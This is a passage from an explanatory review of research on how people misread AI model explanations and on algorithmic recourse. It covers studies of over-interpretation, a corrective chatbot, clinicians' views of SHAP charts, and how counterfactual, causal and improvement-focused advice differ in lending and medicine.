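Much of the other research on misreading concerns mistakes about the model. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. The researchers recruited 200 adults in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. To ensure the explanations were faithful, they used two models that people can read directly, a logistic regression and a decision tree, to predict the risk of a disease.

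Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation. Only one of the two statements could be judged true or false from the explanation. For example, a bar chart of feature importance shows how heavily a model relies on insulin and body mass index, but not whether raising them would increase or decrease the predicted risk. "Cannot infer" was therefore the correct response to a statement that raising them would increase the predicted risk.

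When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants were right 85% of the time with a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with a counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. When it did not, their highest accuracy was 39%, with counterfactuals. "Cannot infer" was correct for four of the eight statements each person judged, but people chose it fewer than two times on average. With the importance chart and the model itself, those who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't.

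Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are also more misleading. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people over-interpret explanations in general. Participants found the model itself hardest to understand, but the regression showed no reliable difference between how often they over-interpreted it and how often they over-interpreted the two easier explanations. They over-interpreted only counterfactuals reliably less often. People who understood more of the stated information also did not over-interpret more. Each kind of explanation had its own statements, so some statements may have been harder to judge than others.

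These mistakes can occur separately from causal mistakes about the world. Someone might know exactly how the model responds to every entry and still believe that changing the real insulin level would prevent the disease.

This may be why counterfactuals performed best in this experiment even though they encouraged causal advice in the salary experiments. Tešić and Hahn tested only counterfactuals, so it is unclear whether a feature-importance chart would have led people to recommend the office plant more or less often.

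Newer experiments still tend to measure understanding of the model. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactuals that give a single value with ones that give a range. Only the ranges led to statistically significant gains over a control group in both understanding of the model and trust in it.

### Correction through conversation

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how people arrive at these over-interpretations and whether a chatbot can correct them. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an imaginary applicant, Alex, who wanted a higher credit card limit and had received a low score. The interviewees saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual explanation and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the prediction for one person changes as one feature varies.

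When an explanation didn't answer a question, the interviewees usually made an assumption about how the explanation worked. Seven of the nine assumed that the features named in a counterfactual were the most important ones. Four thought that a feature's negative SHAP value showed which way to change the feature. One said of three such features that "their values were low and we need to increase them". This resembles the reasoning behind advising Tom to get a plant, except that the aim was a better score. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because a reader needs to know how a method works to see what its output doesn't show.

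Giving people more information did not reliably help. When the interviewees saw all three explanations side by side, some used one to confirm what they had wrongly inferred from another. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation also left many mistakes uncorrected, because it never told people why the original explanation could not answer their questions.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that works out what the user wants to know and checks whether the current explanation can provide it. If it can't, the chatbot says why and then presents an explanation that does. They tested it on 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. One group for each type of explanation had no chatbot, one had a version that only described the limits of the explanation, and one had the full version. People in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of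 two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot, six of which were unanswerable from the explanation. The table shows how often people recognised the unanswerable ones:

| Explanation | No chatbot | Limits only | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These are large improvements. Most of the questions people asked the chatbots couldn't be answered from the explanation, so the conversations may have taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often. But people who used the full chatbot also did better on the answerable questions than people without a chatbot, so they weren't just choosing "cannot tell" every time. The chatbot groups also spent about six minutes longer on the study, and some of the benefit may come from the extra time and practice.

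This correction lasted longer than the tested warning note needed to, since people answered without the chatbot's help. But the test was in the same session, and the study took 14 minutes on average. Neither experiment shows that a correction lasts until the next day.

All the questions were about the model and its scores, so the experiment didn't test whether the chatbot prevents causal mistakes about the world. It might be less effective against those. The chatbot can show which feature mattered most to a prediction by producing another explanation, but no explanation of the model can establish whether a real change would make an applicant more likely to repay. For that question, the chatbot could only describe the explanation's limits. A version that did only this achieved just over half of the full chatbot's improvement with SHAP charts and about two fifths with ICE curves.

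### Doctors and other experts

Experts could be less likely to make causal mistakes because they know more about the subject, or more likely because they have more opportunities to act on an explanation. The property study shows that experts learn from explanations, and published research shows that scientists sometimes over-interpret them. In medicine, where such mistakes could do the most harm, recent studies have often asked professionals for their opinions of explanations.

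*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with professionals who treat heart disease. They liked SHAP charts, and many said the charts matched their clinical experience, although one admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value is. Another had expected a blood marker called NT-proBNP to be the most relevant feature, and said "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". The heart releases NT-proBNP when it is under strain, so the marker predicts heart trouble much as a symptom predicts an illness. A cardiologist will know that, but the participants may know less about other features. The match between chart and expectation reassured them, but it doesn't indicate whether a feature is a cause.

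The review *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* reports that participants in two studies wanted to understand the output rather than the algorithm. One resident physician said, "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works". A doctor who isn't thinking about the algorithm may be more likely to take its explanation as a statement about the patient. The review also describes a worry that less experienced staff would follow recommendations without judging whether they suit the case.

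*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* comes closer to using explanations causally. Five clinicians at one institution rated SHAP explanations of a model's predictions of whether patients' diabetes would go into remission after weight-loss surgery, and generally found them potentially helpful for planning postoperative care. The important features included snacking and how often patients ate. Targeting snacking in a care plan means assuming that snacking less would improve the patient's chances of remission, which the explanations can't establish. The paper treats the SHAP patterns as hypotheses and warns against taking the ratings as evidence of clinical benefit.

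A version of the salary experiment could test which treatment doctors would choose after reading an explanation. Ratings and interviews like these don't measure this. Researchers could give doctors the same patient record and prediction, give half of them a faithful explanation as well, and compare the treatments they choose. The features would have to be less familiar than asthma, since most doctors would spot that mistake.

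## Acting on an explanation: loan applicants and patients

A rejected loan applicant may spend months following advice based on a model's explanation, and a patient may risk their health by doing so. Researchers use the term "recourse" for the steps that would turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one.

### A higher score and a better borrower

An action can change the prediction, the outcome or both. In an invented example, a bank's model estimates the chance of repayment by starting at 40% and adding:

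- 1 point for each £1,000 of income above £20,000
- 3 points for each account in good standing
- 2 points for each year in the current job

The bank lends if the total is at least 80%. An applicant with an income of £30,000, four accounts and five years in the job gets 40 + 10 + 12 + 10 = 72%, so the bank refuses.

Suppose the 72% estimate is accurate for such people. Suppose also that accounts predict repayment only because well-organised people keep more of them, so opening one doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. Extra income helps, but half as much as the model's weight suggests. A budgeting course, which the bank doesn't ask about, would raise their true chance of repaying by three percentage points.

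| Action | Predicted chance of repayment | True chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 72% |
| Open three accounts | 81% | 72% |
| Get a pay rise of £8,000 in the same job | 80% | 76% |
| Take the budgeting course | 72% | 75% |

Telling the applicant that seven accounts would have brought approval would be completely faithful to the model. But if 100 such applicants each opened three more accounts, the bank would lend to all of them and expect 81 to repay, though only 72 would.

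*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes "acceptance", which is a favourable prediction, from "improvement", which is a favourable outcome. It uses "gaming" for getting accepted without improving.

Borrowers can manipulate real credit scores too. Lipton notes that the scoring company FICO uses features that borrowers can change at will, such as the debt ratio and the number of accounts in good standing. Someone who owes $1,000 on a card with a $2,000 limit is using 50% of the available credit. If the card company raises the limit to $4,000, the figure falls to 25%, although the debt is the same. FICO and the credit bureau Experian acknowledge that people can manipulate their ratings and even suggest guides to improving them. Lipton objects that these strategies "do not fundamentally change one's underlying ability to pay a debt".

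### A new job or a pay rise

The bank could also truthfully tell the applicant that an income of £38,000 would have brought approval. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that such explanations rely on the assumption that a change in a feature corresponds to a real action. They make the same criticism of the lists of principal reasons that American lenders send to rejected applicants.

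Applicants cannot change their income without changing something else. If the applicant takes a new job at £38,000, the years in the current job drop to zero and the estimate falls to 40 + 18 + 12 + 0 = 70%. If the applicant stays two more years and gets a rise of only £4,000, the estimate is 40 + 14 + 12 + 14 = 80%, and the bank lends. Barocas and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with a diagram of income and length of employment. An applicant who has heard only about income may not know that changing jobs can lower the estimate.

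This gap between features and actions also leads to gaming. A lender who recommends more accounts in good standing may intend years of careful borrowing, but the applicant can simply open new accounts.

With some models, an applicant can also go too far in the recommended direction. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone who waits too long loses the benefit. Even advice that would get the applicant a loan may be bad for them overall, for instance if staying in a job means giving up better health insurance elsewhere. A lender could tailor its advice by collecting more information about the applicant's life, but the applicant would lose some privacy.

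### Working out what else will change

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed a method that accounts for these side effects. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. To qualify by changing only one of these, the applicant would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

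But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so that balance = 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects the balance. The method, known as causal recourse, then takes three steps:

1. Work out U for this applicant: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to a new value, such as $85,000, and keep U and the savings rule as they are.
3. Calculate the consequences. The balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000.

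A rise of $10,000 is therefore enough. The computer compares the possible actions in this way and recommends the cheapest one that succeeds.

The nearest change in the inputs was to add $5,000 to the balance, but Karimi and colleagues calculate that this would take the applicant about twice as much effort as the pay rise. They measure effort by the size of each change relative to the feature's range in the data. Barocas and colleagues object to such scales because the spread of salaries in a dataset is a poor guide to how hard it is for a particular person to get a pay rise.

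Advice can also fail because changing one feature changes others. Karimi and colleagues imagine a counterfactual explanation that recommends growing rice at a higher altitude. If the temperature drops by 1°C with every 100 metres of altitude, moving the field may not improve the predicted yield. They prove that, in general, changing the features named in a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to produce the inputs it describes only if those features don't affect any others.

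The researchers also tried the method on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classified as risky, the ordinary advice was to wait until he was 38. The causal recourse advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. By the researchers' measure, this took 42% less effort. For 50 rejected people, the ordinary advice required on average 39% more effort than the causal advice with one model and 65% more with another. Nobody followed any of the advice, and the results depend on a causal diagram that the researchers assumed.

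Causal recourse still aims only to change the prediction. Its causal model describes how the features affect each other, but not whether the applicant will repay. If opening accounts is the easiest way to get approved, the method will recommend it.

### Advice that aims at the outcome

In improvement-focused recourse, König and colleagues look for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x) ≥ γ

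Here x is the person's current features, Y = 1 is the favourable outcome and γ is the required probability of that outcome. The prediction Ŷ doesn't appear in the condition. This method's recommendations to the loan applicant would never include opening accounts. To reach a true repayment chance of 80% through income alone, the applicant would need a pay rise of £16,000, twice what the model's explanation implies.

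People who improve also need the model to recognise it. If the predictions are accurate after people have acted, they average γ. Let t be the threshold for acceptance and η the share of people accepted. Nobody's prediction exceeds 1, and the predictions for rejected people are at most t, so γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, which gives

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts at least 90% of the people who follow the advice. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the guarantee falls to 75%.

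König and colleagues compared the methods in four simulated systems, with ten runs of 200 people each. In one, an employer predicts whether programmers are highly skilled. Experience and a degree affect skill, while activity on the code-sharing site GitHub only indicates it. The ranges below cover different versions of each method and different required probabilities.

| Type of advice | Became skilled | Accepted by the model | Accepted by similar models trained on the same data | Average cost |
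|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.3 |
| Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66–86% | 0.1–4.1 |
| Improvement-focused recourse | 93–98% | 93–98% | 93–98% | 4.7–11.2 |

Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended that everyone polish their GitHub profile, which is much easier than earning a degree. In a simulated Covid screening system, following these two methods' recommendations improved the outcome for at most 1% of people, compared with 61–95% for improvement-focused recourse. The gap was smaller, at 17–25% compared with 69–96%, in a system with three features, one of which was an effect of the outcome. The paper's text nonetheless describes the lower rates as close to zero.

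These simulations gave the method the correct causal equations. It needs all of them to tailor advice to one person, or a correct causal diagram with no hidden confounders to base advice on the average effect among similar people. König and colleagues acknowledge that either is rarely available, but insist that "guiding action without causal knowledge is impossible".

The earlier pair of worlds with identical data shows why they are right, because the same advice would work in one and be useless in the other. Even the improvement-focused method would recommend opening accounts if the lender wrongly believed that accounts improve repayment.

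### When many people follow the same advice

By the time an applicant reapplies, the bank may have retrained its model. If thousands of people have opened accounts just to get a loan, the number of accounts will predict repayment less well, and the new model will give it less weight. The bank may then refuse applicants again even though they followed the advice.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, tested this in simulations, one of them based on college admissions data. In the admissions simulation, the acceptance rate for people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse dropped by nearly 80% after the model was retrained on a mixture of old and new applicants. The rate for people who had followed improvement-focused recourse didn't change in any simulation. The researchers had deliberately made gaming the model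 easier than improving, so the 80% is not an estimate of what would happen at a typical college.

They also show that advice to change a genuine cause can fail. In their example, an employer's model accepts anyone with a degree or GitHub activity, and 55% of graduates are qualified. The rejected applicants have neither and tend to be less able in ways the employer can't observe. If they all earn degrees, only 18% become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the share of qualified people among all graduates falls to 43%, below the employer's threshold of 50%, so the retrained model rejects every graduate.

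### What applicants are entitled to know

An applicant could reply that, because the bank refused the loan by applying a rule, they are entitled to know what would have changed the decision, whether or not it would affect repayment. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that if the applicant makes the recommended change, the bank must lend even if it has changed its model in the meantime.

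König and colleagues object that a promise to reward gaming is "a binding commitment to misclassification". But they accept that people need explanations of the model to contest a decision. They imagine someone refused entry to an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid. Advice on how to improve might be to get vaccinated, which would conceal that the refusal was based on country of origin. König and colleagues also allow that gaming may be justified when the model's task is morally questionable.

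The reply makes a convincing case for disclosure, but it doesn't justify presenting the disclosure as advice on becoming a safer borrower. A bank that also has causal evidence about repayment could give applicants both kinds of information, clearly labelled, and let them decide which goal to pursue.

### Reasons for a refusal and the law

Laws that require explanations of decisions mostly require reasons. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. As Barocas and colleagues described the rules in 2019, these must be the actual reasons for the rejection, and lenders in practice give no more than four. Lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can just say "length of residence". Congress hoped that the notices would educate consumers, but the rules as described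 don't require lenders to give advice that works.

The official commentary suggests that lenders find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the invented bank gave those people an average of 15 points for income, 12 for accounts and 13 for years in the job, and gave the rejected applicant 10, 12 and 10. The bank would list income first and length of employment second. It would not mention accounts, even though opening three would have reversed the decision.

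Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often such lists would help applicants get approved. They trained models on public lending datasets and listed the four features with the highest SHAP scores for each rejected person. On one dataset from FICO, a logistic regression rejected 56.1% of people. Of those rejected, 41.0% could have reversed the decision by changing one feature, 36.8% would have had to change several, and 22.2% could not have reversed it.

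For 77.3% of the rejected people, none of the four listed features would have reversed the decision on its own. This includes the 59% of rejected people for whom no single feature would have done so. For the rest, the SHAP list included at least one such feature about 55% of the time. Leaving out features that people can't change, such as age, helped only a little.

Cheon and colleagues propose listing features by what share of the possible changes to each would lead to approval. This shows how useful a feature is for getting a loan, but not for repaying it. In another dataset, they found an applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 whom the model would approve only if that income fell by at least $581. Telling the applicant to earn less would be absurd financial advice, even though it would describe the model correctly.

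European law also focuses on explanation. Barocas and colleagues report that legal scholars disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation creates a right to an explanation, while an official advisory body concluded that the regulation requires explanations of specific decisions. Cheon and colleagues add that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act grants a right to an explanation in areas the Act treats as high-risk. None of these accounts, the latest from 2024, describes a duty to recommend a change that would lead to approval, let alone one that would improve the outcome.

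### A patient with a high risk score

A loan applicant can benefit from a better prediction alone, because it gets them the loan, whereas a patient normally gains nothing from a lower risk score if the risk itself stays the same.

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, argue that doctors and patients often want causal information. In their example, a cardiologist tells a patient that SCORE-2, a model that predicts ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, rates their risk as high. The patient will want to know why, and what they can do about it. An explanation of the model can show which characteristics raised the estimate and which changes to the inputs would lower it, but it can't guarantee that making those changes in real life would protect the patient.

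The cardiologist may still be able to give good advice. Smoking is one of the model's inputs, and there is strong evidence from outside the model that quitting reduces the risk of heart disease. Advice to quit is based on that evidence, and would be just as sound if the explanation had ranked smoking last.

Carriero and colleagues show that a good model can rank it last. They simulated 20,000 hospital patients and trained a model to diagnose kidney disease. It performed well on new patients, with an AUC of 0.80, but its SHAP values would have been a poor guide to treatment:

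| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on kidney disease | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | Strongest feature, raises predicted risk | None | Diabetes, which the model did not include, leads to both |
| Age | Lowers predicted risk | Raises risk | The data cover only hospital patients |
| Smoking | Weakest feature | Raises risk | It acts through high blood pressure, which the model already includes |

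Stopping insulin would not prevent kidney disease and would probably harm a diabetic patient. The pattern for age arises because old age and kidney disease both put people in hospital. A young patient is less likely to be there because of age, so kidney disease is more likely to be the reason.

The asthma case carried a similar danger, but doctors recognised that pattern as suspicious. Carriero and colleagues warn that this kind of check is much harder when a model has hundreds of features. The check can also raise false alarms, since the surprising result for age correctly describes hospital patients and doesn't mean that the model is faulty.

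Carriero and colleagues add that even a model built to answer one causal question, such as what would happen if a patient stopped smoking, usually supports a causal reading of that feature alone. They didn't survey doctors or patients, so their paper is an argument about what people need to know for a medical decision and doesn't measure what doctors or patients ask for.

### No records of people following the advice

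Nearly all the numbers on recourse come from simulations or from old datasets collected for other purposes. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) reports that there is no known public dataset of real recourse, and that even the standard example of a bank telling an applicant how to get a loan "does not seem to exist outside of literature". The closest equivalents are American reason codes, one of which lists too many bank cards with high balances without specifying a number.

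In 2022, *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* noted that evaluations with real users were still missing, partly because it is hard to create a realistic situation in which people feel a machine has treated them unfairly. In April 2026, *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* still listed reliable evaluation data among the requirements for using causal recourse in practice, along with ways to handle hidden confounders and incomplete causal knowledge.

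A lender could fill much of this gap by randomly assigning rejected applicants to receive the usual reasons, a counterfactual explanation, or improvement-focused advice. It would then record what the applicants did, whether it approved them when they reapplied, and whether they repaid. Approval rates alone would not distinguish applicants who had become better borrowers from those who had only opened more accounts.
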